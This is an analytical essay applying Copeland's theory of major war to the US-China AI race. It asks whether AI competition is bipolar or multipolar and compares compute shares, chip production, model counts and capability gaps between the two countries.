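# Is the AI Race Bipolar or Multipolar? Counting Poles and the Threshold for Major War

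## Why the number of great powers matters to a state in decline

Dynamic differentials theory, proposed by the political scientist Dale Copeland, is an explanation of how the largest wars begin. *The Origins of Major War* (Copeland, 2013; first published in 2000) traces such wars to strong states that expected to grow weaker. The "differentials" are gaps in strength between great powers, and they are "dynamic" because Copeland considers the direction in which the gaps are changing as well as their size. In Copeland's theory, how strong a declining state must be before it will risk an attack depends on whether it faces one other great power or several.

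The theory also applies to artificial intelligence. If AI moves power from some states to others, the risk of war may depend on whether the race is between two states or more. Much of the policy debate assumes two. In *The AI Balance of Power*, Segal, of the American think tank the Council on Foreign Relations, describes the race as a contest between the United States and China, though one in which private laboratories increasingly rival states in power and reach. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, the security analyst Mazarr warns that if either country thought the other was close to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), it might fear subjugation. Mazarr adds that great powers facing such threats have sometimes resorted to preventive war, which means starting a war now for fear of having to fight or give way later from a weaker position.

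Compute is the processing capacity, mostly specialised chips in data centres, that developers use to train and run AI models. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks. A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability that exists at the time. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) sets no fixed level of training compute for the label and notes that the boundary moves as the technology advances. A country can therefore drop behind the frontier without losing any chips or engineers if developers elsewhere advance further.

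A lead in AI may not shift the balance of power between states. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, assumes that AGI arrives and proposes five ways it could alter the balance between the United States and China: faster economic growth, influence over the world's information, new military capabilities, large-scale loss of control over the AI, and downstream political effects. A government that had AGI would still have to turn it into wealth or force at a tolerable cost, and might fail. In Copeland's theory, though, the danger begins if the rival state's leaders merely expect it to succeed.

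### Major war, and the fear of a peaceful rival

Copeland reserves the term "major war" for conflicts in which all the great powers in the system take part, they fight all-out with full mobilisation, and there is a strong possibility that one or more of them will cease to exist as a sovereign state. If the United States and China fought a limited war over Taiwan, it would be a catastrophe but not a major war in this sense.

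Under the first attribute, a war counts as major only if it involves all the great powers. Any all-out war in a world with only two great powers meets this condition if they fight each other. If there are five, two of them can fight to exhaustion while the other three stay out, and the war does not count as major. So part of the difference between a world with two great powers and a world with several follows from the definition alone, without any argument about incentives.

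In Copeland's theory, a declining state may start such a war even against a rival that is doing it no harm. The theory assumes that states are rational, seek security, and remain uncertain about what others will want in the future. The last assumption is the most important. Because no authority can enforce promises between great powers, a declining state has to consider what its rival might do in ten or twenty years, with new leaders and greater strength. Even if it does not think the rival hostile, a modest chance that a much stronger neighbour would one day make demands it could not refuse may be enough to lead it to war, if its odds of surviving one are better now than they will be then.

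Patell and Guest (2026) examine the same difficulty for AI in *Demonstrating Restraint*, asking how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use very powerful AI to destroy them. They find two obstacles. The first, which they call the type shift problem, is that a country's leaders change, and so do the aims of those who stay, so even a sincere assurance describes only the present government. Rivals may also suspect that American aims would turn aggressive as dominance came within reach. The second, the power shift problem, is that how a country behaves while others can still constrain it reveals little about how it would behave once they could not.

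To avoid war, the rising state could promise restraint in return for the declining state not attacking, but both sides know when they sign that the rising state will be strong enough to break its promise by the time it has to keep it. Patell and Guest point to work by the political scientist Robert Powell, who showed that bargaining can collapse into war for this reason even when each side has complete information about the other. Better intelligence and franker diplomacy would therefore prevent some wars that begin in misunderstanding, but not a war that begins this way.

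Hegemonic stability theory, which A. F. K. Organski and Robert Gilpin developed, holds instead that the danger comes from the rising state, which goes to war as it draws level with the leading power to seize the status and rewards that the existing order denies it. Copeland replies that a state which is still gaining has no reason to fight yet. Whether it wants prestige or safety, it can get the same prize later with fewer losses and better odds. This reply is strong, but it depends on the rising state's confidence that it will keep rising. If its leaders come to think it has peaked, Copeland would count it as a declining state. That keeps the theory consistent, but it also means that nobody can classify a state as rising or declining from production figures without evidence of what its leaders expected.

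### One great rival or several

Political scientists call a great power a pole when every other great power must take it into account in a general war. A system with two poles is bipolar, and one with several is multipolar. According to Copeland, a declining state in a multipolar system is likely to start a major war only when it has "a significant level of military superiority", but in a bipolar system it may attack when it is "only roughly equal" to its rival, and occasionally when it is weaker.

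Both thresholds compare a state's military strength with that of other individual great powers, and neither has a specified ratio. Copeland cites an estimate that Germany in 1914 was almost as strong as Britain, Russia and France together, which gives some sense of what "significant" means. A state only a little ahead of its nearest competitor falls well short of that standard, so in a multipolar system it would be expected to keep the peace even as it declines.

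Two things discourage a declining state from attacking when there are several other great powers. The first is that the others can form a coalition, since a state that tries to escape decline by dominating the system threatens all of them. If the attacker is only as strong as each of the others, it would then face several times its own strength.

The second restraint doesn't require a coalition. A war between equals is long and ruinous, and powers that stay out of it go on building factories and armies. The attacker may win and still end up weaker than a neighbour that didn't fight, having brought on the decline it went to war to avoid. This restraint is in one respect more reliable than the first. Alliances can fail to form, and governments often hope that somebody else will do the fighting, but even a selfish and passive third power gains from a war between others. The attacker has to consider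 that gain whatever the third power promises or intends.

Neither restraint applies when there are only two great powers. Each has only one opponent that counts, no combination of smaller states can make up for that opponent's defeat, and no other great power is left to benefit from the war. Rough equality may therefore be enough for a declining state to attack. This is also why Copeland can include the second-ranked state among those that might start a major war. A government that thinks its odds of winning are somewhat worse than even today, and expects them to be far worse in ten years, may still decide to fight now.

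Classical realists, the older school of balance-of-power thinkers, also preferred several great powers to two, because several can shift their alliances to offset whichever is strongest. Copeland accepts the point about alliances and faults the school for working from snapshots. Two equal powers look balanced in a snapshot. If one of them is sliding, the equality is an argument for striking before it disappears. (Neorealists, who explain state behaviour chiefly by the structure of the international system, take the opposite view and think two powers safer than many.)

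The presence of several great powers raises the threshold for an attack, but a declining state strong enough to meet it is still dangerous. An additional country raises the threshold only if it is strong enough to affect the outcome of a general war. A weaker state adds little to a coalition and stands to gain little from the belligerents' exhaustion. Listing the countries with AI laboratories or data centres therefore does not establish whether the race is multipolar unless someone also shows which of them are poles.

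### Decline that looks deep and inevitable

Great powers often lose ground to one another, and they usually do not start major wars over it. Copeland's third main assertion is that major war becomes more likely when leaders see decline as both deep and inevitable, meaning that they expect their state to fall far and believe nothing short of war could stop it. A government that expects a small loss can accept it, and one that expects a large but reversible loss has better options than war, such as reforming its economy or spending more on arms.

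Copeland divides power into three kinds. Military power is the force a state can already use. Economic power is what its economy now produces. Potential power consists of the population, resources, technology and skills that could later become economic and military strength. The danger comes from a state that leads in military power but trails in the other two. It has a chance of winning a war now, but once its military lead begins to shrink, it has few means of restoring it, while its rival still has a great deal to mobilise. A state that is behind in military power but ahead in the other two has little reason to start a war, because it can expect its position to improve.

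Copeland also allows for power oscillations, in which the military balance shifts one way for a while and may shift back, for instance because the two sides' arms programmes deliver weapons at different times. An oscillation can cause alarm, even a crisis, but it differs from a decline with no limit.

AI is hard to place in this scheme because the same gap between two countries can look like an oscillation or a continuing decline. It resembles an oscillation if a rival's best model is a few months ahead and the next release may close the gap. Patell and Guest also raise the possibility that a small initial lead in AI development could compound into a much larger one. Leaders who believed this would see a gap of a few months as the start of a decline with no end. Those who expected to catch up, or to gain an advantage in another field, would have reason to wait, so Patell and Guest think reassurance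 might only need to hold until the strategic situation changes.

Expectations matter more with AI than with tanks or warships. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, observe that AI is harder to count than planes and missiles, and that existing assessments of its capabilities are imprecise and often wrong. Two governments could look at the same laboratories and disagree about which of their states was declining, and each could even conclude that its own was.

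### What nuclear weapons change

Under the argument so far, a government might deliberately start a war because it would probably win. That choice makes little sense against a rival that can retaliate with nuclear weapons, because the attacker would risk its own destruction to avoid a loss of position. Superiority in conventional forces does not change this as long as the rival's arsenal can survive a first strike.

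Copeland therefore widens the theory so that leaders weigh the danger of further decline against the danger of an inadvertent spiral into major war. Their options range from concessions and reassurance, through arms build-ups and efforts to contain the rival, to deliberately starting a crisis and finally war itself. A harder policy may slow or reverse the decline, but it also makes the other side more fearful. In a crisis, fear can lead a government to strike because it thinks it is about to be struck, or to stand firm because it has staked too much prestige to back down. Leaders adopt harder policies for as long as they think each step reduces the danger from decline by more than it raises the risk of an unintended war.

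In the nuclear age, the theory predicts that a declining state will rarely plan a major war, but that its leaders will accept more risk of one when the decline is deeper and more certain. Copeland finds this pattern in the crises of the early Cold War, where the state that foresaw its own decline began the dangerous period.

The two restraints on an attacker apply less fully to a declining state that starts a crisis. A third great power can still take sides, and that prospect may make the declining state more careful. But a bystander gains only if the belligerents wear each other out, which doesn't happen when a crisis ends without fighting. A neutral third power might inherit what is left after a nuclear exchange, but leaders who start a crisis believe they can stop short of one. The number of great powers may therefore matter less in decisions to run risks than it did in decisions to attack.

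In later books Copeland develops the same trade-off as "dynamic realism". According to Responsible Statecraft's *Why great powers fight, and why they cooperate*, he argues that states must do enough to protect their position without provoking the hostility they fear. Trade is a large part of his argument, since a state that expects to lose access to vital markets can foresee its decline as clearly as one that is losing an arms race. He therefore advises Washington to keep enough military strength in East Asia to deter China, and to assure Beijing that commerce will continue so long as China avoids aggression. He warns that all-out economic containment could push China towards conflict over Taiwan or the South China Sea. A policy meant to halt one power's decline can thus convince a rival that its own decline is coming.

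Rendall and colleagues, who cite Copeland, take a similar position on AI. They find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something ostensibly harmless, such as training a model. But they think either country might risk nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, to keep the other from gaining a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let it impose its will on every rival.

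## What makes a state a great power, and how AI fits the test

Scholars count one, two or three great powers today, though they use much the same figures for armies and economies. Toft (2025), in *From Unipolarity to Bipolarity*, attributes most of the disagreement to different ideas of what a great power must have. The choice of definition matters for Copeland's theory because counting three great powers instead of two adds Russia, a state that could join a coalition against an attacker or profit from staying out of the war.

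### Three tests for a pole

Kenneth Waltz, the founder of neorealism, argued in *Theory of International Politics* (1979) that a state's rank depends on its combined score across population and territory, resources, economic capability, military strength, and political stability and competence. A state cannot become a pole by excelling at only one of these because, as Waltz argued in *Structural Realism after the Cold War* (2000), a state with most of a great power's capabilities is vulnerable to others that have the ones it lacks. His example was Japan, which had the economy of a great power but no nuclear weapons. Waltz offered no formula for weighing the items, so two people can apply the test to the same country and disagree.

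John Mearsheimer, another realist, proposes a narrower, more military test. *Two's Company, Three's a Crowd* (Motin, 2024) quotes him as saying that a great power must be able to "put up a serious fight in an all-out conventional war" against the strongest state in the world. It must have a reasonable prospect of dragging that state into a war of attrition and leaving it badly weakened, even if it could not win. Mearsheimer adds that in the nuclear age a great power also needs a nuclear deterrent that can survive an attack. Motin excludes China from the great powers of the later Cold War because, whatever the size of its army, it had no assured ability to strike back after a nuclear attack.

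Copeland's division of power into military, economic and potential serves a different purpose. It separates what a state could do in a war today from where its strength is heading. The count of poles that matters for the threshold for major war depends mainly on existing military forces. A frontier model is at first part of a country's potential power, like its other technology and skills, and becomes military power only when armed forces can use it.

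### Why the counts differ

Brooks and Wohlforth define polarity in *Brooks and Wohlforth Reply* (2023) as the distribution of the resources that states can use to pursue their aims. By that definition, they find the world closer to having one pole than two or several. They cite the US military and economy, the large US share of leading technology firms, and US alliances. Much of their argument depends on technology. In *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers in the Twenty-First Century* (2016), they argued that China, unlike past rising powers, was at a much lower technological level than the leading state. They also thought it had become harder to turn a large economy into a first-rate military. They put China in its own category, above Germany, Japan and Russia but far below the United States.

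On this count, Copeland's question about whether there are two great powers or several does not apply, because a major war needs at least two. But a nuclear war between the United States and China would be just as destructive if only one of them qualified as a pole.

In his reply *The End of the American Era* (2023), Joshua Shifrinson accepts that the United States is the most powerful country but denies that this makes the world unipolar. Motin similarly notes that contemporaries recognised Austria-Hungary and Italy as great powers although both trailed in industry and technology. The technological gap between the United States and China has also narrowed since 2016. In *Back to Bipolarity*, Lind (2024) cites research that ranks China highly in patents, research spending and high-technology exports, and that names China and the United States as the two world leaders in emerging technologies,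 including AI.

Lind also measures how unequal great powers have been. She takes a list of great powers between 1820 and 1990 on which historians and political scientists broadly agree, and compares each, decade by decade, with the leading state of its time. The median great power had an economy only 27% the size of the leader's. The middle half of the cases ran from 17% to 45%, which Lind treats as the normal range. Income per head was a poor guide to great-power status. Many rich countries were never great powers, while Japan was one before the Second World War on a fairly low income. Multiplying GDP by GDP per head worked better, because it accounts for both size and sophistication.

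The table compares China and Russia with the median, using Lind's figures and Toft's summary of them. Each number is a percentage of the leading state's level.

| Measure | Median great power, historically | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | 27 | 133 | about 20 |
| GDP multiplied by GDP per head | 15 | 42 | 9 |
| Military spending | 48 | 32 | 8.8 |
| Military personnel | 175 | 153 | about 100 |

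China is the only country besides the United States that reaches the thresholds on all these measures. Russia is near the bottom of the economic ranges, and its military spending is too low to qualify.

Øystein Tunsjø, in a 2018 book that Lind and Toft both use, also counts two poles, but he does so by comparing the gaps in power between states. A top-tier state must be among the strongest and also far stronger than the third-ranked state, as the United States and the Soviet Union were compared with Britain in the Cold War. Tunsjø finds a similar gap between China and the next state today. Maher, also writing in 2018, counts two poles as well. In *New Article*, a short post announcing *Back to Bipolarity*, Lind predicts that bipolarity will last for some time and that India's rise is the development most likely to end it.

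The thresholds are less exact than they look in the table. The normal range covers the middle half of the historical observations, so a quarter of them fall below it by definition. A low score is therefore evidence against Russia's great-power status, but not conclusive. Spending figures at market exchange rates also understate the forces of a country that pays its soldiers in a low-valued local currency, as Lind says of China and as is presumably true of Russia. None of the measures includes nuclear weapons, which Lind thinks help a great power but are not enough to make a country one.

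Mearsheimer and Motin count three great powers. Motin grants that China is far ahead of Russia in population and wealth, but still counts Russia because it has a formidable military, an arms industry that can sustain that military without outside help, and a massive nuclear arsenal.

The war in Ukraine has made it harder to argue that Russia meets the conventional half of Mearsheimer's test for a great power. Toft observes that before the 2022 invasion Ukraine's economy and military budget were about a tenth of Russia's, yet Russia still struggled to win a decisive victory. Toft argues that such a state could hardly give the United States a serious fight. Ukraine did have roughly €250 billion in Western aid, by Toft's own figure, and Mearsheimer requires only that a great power be able to impose a war of attrition, which Russia plainly did. But Russia did so overland against a neighbour,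 and doing the same to the United States would be a far larger undertaking. Toft therefore has the stronger argument on conventional forces, though it doesn't affect the nuclear half of the test.

### Leaders in AI and great powers

None of these tests counts AI laboratories. Lind leaves out technology, arguing that size, income and military effort were enough to identify the great powers of the past, which were also the most advanced countries of their day. A small, rich country that trained the best AI model in the world would still lack the population, economy and military forces of a pole, much like the many countries with high incomes per head that never became great powers.

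A country can also be a pole while trailing in AI. Russia is the obvious candidate, since it is well behind the United States and China as a developer but has nuclear forces that could devastate either. A count of the states that matter to the threshold for major war might have to include Russia, even though it would not be on a list of states that build frontier AI.

Waltz held that two countries reach nuclear parity once each can strike back after an attack, whatever the relative size of their arsenals. In 2000 China had five to seven missiles that could hit almost any American target, and a dozen or more that could reach the west coast. Waltz doubted that Washington would risk losing Seattle, San Francisco and San Diego on the assumption that it had found and destroyed them all. Russia has a far larger arsenal than China had then.

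Such a third arsenal would restrain the other two powers because, as Motin argues, a power that fights a nuclear war with one rival may have too few weapons left to deter the other. This is a nuclear version of Copeland's bystander restraint, and Russia can be the bystander even if it has no competitive AI model. Russia would offer less as a coalition partner, because its conventional forces have the weaknesses Toft describes and Motin expects Moscow to stay preoccupied with Europe whatever happens in East Asia.

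Waltz did not think nuclear weapons alone made a state a great power either, despite his attention to deterrence. His 2000 article named the European Union (or a coalition led by Germany), China and Japan as the candidates to become the next great powers. It placed Russia only "in a more distant future", although Russia already had a large arsenal. Counting Russia today means accepting Mearsheimer's test over Waltz's, or holding that a state that can inherit the aftermath of a war should count regardless of its economy.

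AI could also reduce the value of Russia's forces over time, as earlier technological change did. Lind cites the view that Russia was the strongest military power in Europe around 1820, and attributes its defeat in the Crimean War largely to its falling behind in technology. Standard measures can miss such a change while it is happening. Brooks and Wohlforth complain that the indexes scholars used in the later Cold War ignored the growing importance of technology, and so missed the decline in Soviet power. Lind reports that one well-known index showed the Soviet Union overtaking the United States in the 1970s.

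Russia's conventional forces would probably lose value before its nuclear forces. If American or Chinese commanders could use AI to find targets and direct drones much faster than Russian commanders could, Russia's prospects in a serious fight would worsen further. To devalue Russia's nuclear forces, a country leading in AI would have to locate almost all of Russia's missiles, submarines and bombers, destroy them or cut them off from their commanders before they could launch, and intercept whatever was left. Stopping almost all of them may not be enough if a handful of surviving warheads can destroy several cities.

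The advantage would also have to last. Russia could build more warheads, develop new ways of delivering them, or prepare to launch sooner, and the leading state would need to stay ahead of each response. Its government would also have to trust a capability that it could never fully test before using it. Russia keeps its deterrent unless all these conditions hold. If they do, Russia would spend the intervening years in much the same position as the declining states in Copeland's theory.

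### Poles and alliances

Brooks and Wohlforth list alliances among America's strengths. This combines how power is distributed with how states group together, which Wayman's *Bipolarity and War* (*Journal of Peace Research*, 1984) treats separately. In Wayman's terms, a system is "power bipolar" when two hostile states are so much stronger than the rest that they can defend themselves without help. It is "cluster bipolar" when most states belong to one of two hostile camps and few or none stand between them.

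Two dominant powers and two opposing camps can each exist without the other. Wayman illustrates this with Europe since 1919. Between the First World War and Hitler's rise, Europe had several strong powers but not two fixed camps. In the Second World War it still had several strong powers, but they fought in two coalitions whose members depended on one another. By the early 1950s there were two dominant powers and two camps. By the early 1970s the same two powers were still dominant, but the camps had begun to loosen.

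Wayman then measured both features among the major powers about every five years from 1815 to 1965. Wayman measured the distribution of power by the top two powers' share of all major-power capabilities. For alliances, Wayman counted states as one bloc if each had a defence pact with all the others, then compared the number of blocs and unattached powers with the total number of major powers. There was almost no correlation between the two measures (0.01).

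Wayman acknowledges that defence pacts are a rough guide to friendship. The Cold War may also be an exception, since other researchers found that the two kinds of bipolarity rose together in those years. Wayman suggests that smaller states may gather around two leaders only when those leaders are overwhelmingly strong. Even so, 150 years of data give little reason to infer the number of poles from the number of camps.

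There may be three poles in AI even if states form two camps, with Britain, Japan and most of the European Union siding with the United States, and Russia siding with China. Motin would expect two camps in a system of three poles, because the weaker two tend to combine against the strongest, yet people often infer from the two camps that there are only two poles.

A third power's alignment affects whether it would join a coalition against an attacker, but that power could gain from staying out whichever side it favoured. An American government considering an attack on China would have to plan for Russia as a likely opponent. A Chinese government considering an attack on the United States could hope for Russian help, or at least neutrality, but it would still have to consider how strong Russia would be compared with a China exhausted by war.

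An ally that trains capable models in its own AI industry strengthens the American camp, but it is not a separate pole if it needs Washington's permission to buy the chips.

### Four conditions for a credible third AI power

A third AI power is a state or bloc, other than the United States and China, that can build and use frontier AI without the consent of either. It would raise the threshold for major war only if both countries had to take it into account in a general war. The tests for a pole suggest four conditions it would have to meet. The list is a synthesis that none of the scholars above sets out, and most of them were writing about armies rather than AI.

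A candidate needs frontier capability, meaning models close to the best available and the means to put them to military and economic use. Judging by history, it need not match the leaders. The Soviet Union sustained the Cold War with less than half of American GDP, and many of the states Lind classes as great powers had economies only a quarter or a third the size of the largest. But those ratios may not hold for AI. If a small lead can compound, as Patell and Guest think possible, a country that is close enough to the leaders today could be too far behind to catch up in a few years' time.

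A state also needs to control the inputs to AI, chiefly chips, electricity, data centres and engineers. Motin excludes India from the great powers because it depends on foreign weapons, technologies and natural resources. Complete self-sufficiency would be too strict a standard for AI, since no country makes every part of the supply chain. A more practical test is whether Washington or Beijing could stop the state's progress by refusing to sell it something, and how quickly. Lind's account of American controls on advanced semiconductors shows that a leader is willing to try this, and that a country as large as China can adapt. Chips already in a data centre keep working after sales stop, so dependence on foreign suppliers might make little difference in a short war but be decisive over a ten-year rivalry.

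The third condition is independent political decision-making. Waltz judged in 2000 that the European Union had the population, resources, technology and military capabilities it needed, but lacked the organisation and collective will to use them, since it could act in foreign and military affairs only with its members' consent. A single state may also choose not to use its capabilities. Waltz thought it was an anomaly for a rich country to choose not to become a great power, and that the choice would be hard to sustain. He expected Japan's reluctance to acquire nuclear weapons to fade, but 24 years later Motin found that Japan still had neither nuclear weapons nor a large military. We risk the same mistake if we predict that a country will turn a strong AI industry into strategic power simply because it could.

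Finally, the country must be able to deter an attack or fight one off. Otherwise it could lose its data centres in the first days of a war, or be threatened into giving up their use. AI might provide some of the protection, through cyber operations or autonomous weapons, but it seems unlikely to replace the survivable nuclear deterrent that Mearsheimer requires. How much force the country needs depends on which of Copeland's restraints applies. It need only be too dangerous to attack if it is to gain from staying out of a war, but it must also be able to fight beyond its borders if it is to strengthen a coalition.

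If a country fails any of the four criteria, the leaders can discount it, because they could outpace it, cut off its supplies, count on its government not to act, or threaten it into standing aside. Russia makes its own decisions and can deter both leaders, but it has no frontier AI, so it may be a pole without being a third AI power.

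## The case for counting two: the United States and China

The United States and China come closer than any other countries to meeting all four conditions on their own. Segal calls the AI world "currently bipolar", with these two dominant. By Segal's figures, the United States had 40 notable AI models in 2024, China 15 and Europe three. As of May 2025, the United States had about 75% of the world's GPU cluster performance and China had 15%. GPUs are the chips used to train and run most AI models, and a cluster links thousands of them to work on a single task.

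The cluster figures come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the resources behind AI. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports them as shares of its own dataset, which covers a sample of the world's clusters. Germany, Japan and France, which used to lead in conventional supercomputing, had only marginal shares of that sample.

The case for two poles depends mostly on how far the United States and China are ahead of everyone else, which is how Tunsjø compares states in general. The two don't have to be equal. In 2024 China had five times as many notable models as Europe, while the United States had fewer than three times as many as China.

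### Compute, chips, talent and energy in 2026

Newer estimates show the same order but a smaller Chinese share of compute. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that since 2022, 72% of AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes for itself. Epoch AI uses customs records, which are informative because companies package almost all advanced AI chips in Taiwan. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news article on the estimates, reports that the American share of newly acquired compute rose to 78% in the first half of 2026. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number, so its low share of compute is partly due to weaker chips.

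People in nearly 150 countries use AI, but two countries largely control the infrastructure behind it, according to GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren’t* (2026). Large data centres are even more concentrated. China had three of the 60 largest in operation or under construction in July 2026, according to Liang's *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (2026). Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates the capacity of Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia at 81,000 H100-equivalents, a unit that expresses any mix of chips as an equivalent number of Nvidia H100s. That is 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

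China can't easily make up the difference with its own factories. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce about 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, against 23 million for Nvidia. Huawei makes about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, and each has roughly one-seventh the performance on paper. The main obstacle is high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that supplies data to the processor at high speed. Huawei has been using up a stockpile of foreign memory, and with Chinese-made memory alone its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as China's whole usable supply that year, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

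The gap is much narrower in models. In 2025 the United States produced 50 notable models, China 30 and South Korea five, according to Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2026). These counts treat small and huge models equally. When Poleg added up the estimated training compute of the models in Epoch AI's database, the United States and China accounted for nearly all of it.

Talent is harder to assign to a country, because researchers move. Segal reports that China trains close to half of the world's top-tier AI researchers, while the United States attracts the most talented. Many of those who leave China do so for higher salaries and far more compute, Dan Wang writes in *America and China* (Freedom Frequency, Hoover Institution, 2026). That pull may be weakening. Stanford HAI finds that the United States still has by far the most AI researchers and developers, but that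 the number of AI scholars moving there has fallen by 89% since 2017, and by 80% in the last year alone. If more Chinese researchers stay home, China could gain in talent even as it falls further behind in chips.

Electricity is the input in which the two countries are closest. ARI's *The Weakest Link* puts data centres' electricity use in 2024 at 184 to 231 terawatt-hours in the United States and 140 in China. These figures cover data centres of every kind, so they are weak evidence about AI in particular, but they suggest that China is shorter of chips than of power. American companies are shorter of power than of chips, and *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) identifies grid capacity and permitting as limits on the American lead.

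### The effective number of competitors

Shares like these can be turned into a count with a formula that economists use to measure how concentrated a market is. Square each competitor's share, add up the squares, and divide 1 by the total:

N = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …)

Two equal competitors give 2, and three equal ones give 3. If one of two competitors is larger, the result falls between 1 and 2, because squaring gives more weight to the larger share.

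For cluster performance in May 2025, squaring the American share of 0.75 gives 0.5625, and squaring the Chinese share of 0.15 gives 0.0225. The sum is 0.585, and 1 divided by 0.585 is 1.71. The remaining 10% makes hardly any difference, since the result would be 1.68 even if a single country owned all of it. The 58 models of 2024 divide into shares of about 69%, 26% and 5%, which give a result of 1.83.

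| Measure | United States | China | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU cluster performance, May 2025 | 75% | 15% | 1.7 |
| AI compute acquired since 2022, as of October 2026 | 72% | about 10% | 1.8 to 1.9 |
| Notable models, 2024 (Europe: 3) | 40 | 15 | 1.8 |
| Notable models, 2025 (South Korea: 5) | 50 | 30 | 2.1 |

None of these results is close to three, so the index is good evidence against a world of several equal AI powers. It is much weaker evidence on whether there are two poles or one. If the United States had 75% of the world's compute and 25 other countries had 1% each, there would be no second power, yet the effective number would be 1.77, slightly higher than the May 2025 figure.

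The two rows on compute have a similar problem. China's share is lower in the newer estimate, but the effective number is higher because countries other than the two leaders have a larger combined share. The datasets differ, so this isn't a trend. The index also treats each country as one competitor, although private companies own most of the American compute. And it doesn't measure what a given share lets a country do, which is what matters for deciding whether China is a pole.

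### Does the United States stand alone?

Brooks and Wohlforth's view that the world is closer to one pole than to two has a counterpart in AI. It is supported on compute alone, where the United States leads China by more than China leads those below it. Wang puts US compute at about seven times China's, and Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the ratio at nine to one. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts China at about 11% of the world's AI compute, measured by the power the chips draw, and assumes 15% by 2031, against around 5% for Europe. That would give China three times as much as Europe, and the United States more than four times as much as China.

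Revenue and investment are just as unequal. China's six leading AI firms together earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, Epoch AI estimates. Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion over three years, while Microsoft alone spent about $80 billion on AI in 2025, according to the American think tank Brookings.

Part of China's strength also comes from the United States and its suppliers. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. Its median estimate of 660,000 is roughly a third of all the compute China had. Customs data show one sign of this trade. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. American agencies have also accused six Chinese companies of training their models on American ones, which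 is known as distillation. But the companies have also become more efficient, and analysts quoted in *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens, Chinese AI labs are tightening* (Osmonbekov, 2026) said distillation was not the only explanation for their progress.

China's reliance on American chips and models casts doubt on its status as a pole. That reliance would matter less in a short war than in a long rivalry, because China can keep using the chips and models it already has. The United States is also vulnerable, since both countries rely on Taiwan, where a single company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. Epoch AI judges China to be 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to shocks in the chip supply.

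The American lead in compute also depends partly on policy. According to CFR, the think tank that published Segal's assessment, selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more AI computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, argues for keeping such chips from China and warns that American compute could help China catch up or take the lead by 2028. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and would benefit from the controls it recommends. Even so, a lead that Washington could give up in a year or two is a weaker basis for calling the world unipolar than one based on population or territory.

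### A gap of months

Chinese models are months behind American ones, but they would be years behind if compute translated directly into capability. Sebastian Raschka, a machine-learning researcher, calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best Chinese model with downloadable weights was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. On Epoch AI's index of capabilities, the best open-weight models have been four months behind on average since January 2026. Both figures measure the gap between the two countries only indirectly, but they are useful because the strongest open-weight models are Chinese.

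Other estimates are larger. Wang estimates that American laboratories lead by six to nine months. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap could reach nine months as export controls and a crackdown on distillation take effect. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the October gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months.

Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?* compared open and closed models on 17 benchmarks and found that open models trailed by four to six months on benchmarks with public questions, but by eight to ten months on those with private questions. Developers can prepare for a public test, deliberately or by accident, so the private results are probably a better guide to how models perform on unfamiliar work. All such comparisons also leave out unreleased models.

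The same lag in months can mean a large or small difference in ability, depending on how quickly models are improving. Measured by score instead, the best American model was just 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one in March 2026, according to Stanford HAI.

### Which gap matters for military power

Armed forces usually take years to buy a new system, train people to use it and change how they fight. For much of that work, a six-month-old model will do nearly as well as the newest one. A Chinese army that used good models throughout its logistics, intelligence and drone units could outperform an American one that had better models but used them less. The gap between the two countries' best models would matter more if the newest model could do something earlier ones could not, and a commander could use that advantage before the other side caught up.

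Cyberattacks are the most likely case, because an attacker needs to find only one flaw before the defender repairs it. But even here, a country can use an older model to attack software that its rival hasn't yet updated. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM 5.3, an open-weight Chinese model, turned security fixes for six releases of the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the updates, for roughly $1,000 per release.

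The more compute a country has, the more copies of a model it can run at once. Parrack argues that a nine-to-one advantage in compute would let the United States field about nine times as many AI workers as China, even if its models were no better. It could then assign several AI defenders to every Chinese AI attacker and still have more workers everywhere else. The advantage could be even larger after subtracting the compute used for research. If the United States had nine units of compute and China had one, and China used half a unit for research and an American laboratory matched it, the United States would have 8.5 units left for other uses and China would have half a unit, a ratio of 17 to one.

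This argument is strong for cyber operations and intelligence analysis, which consist almost entirely of computation. It is weaker where AI has to act through drones, ships or missiles, because an extra million AI planners won't help a navy that has run out of missiles. A country's compute also doesn't all belong to its armed forces. Most American capacity serves paying customers, and Parrack considers the possibility that China might pool its compute while the United States could not. Segal counts the Chinese government's close relationship with its technology firms among China's advantages.

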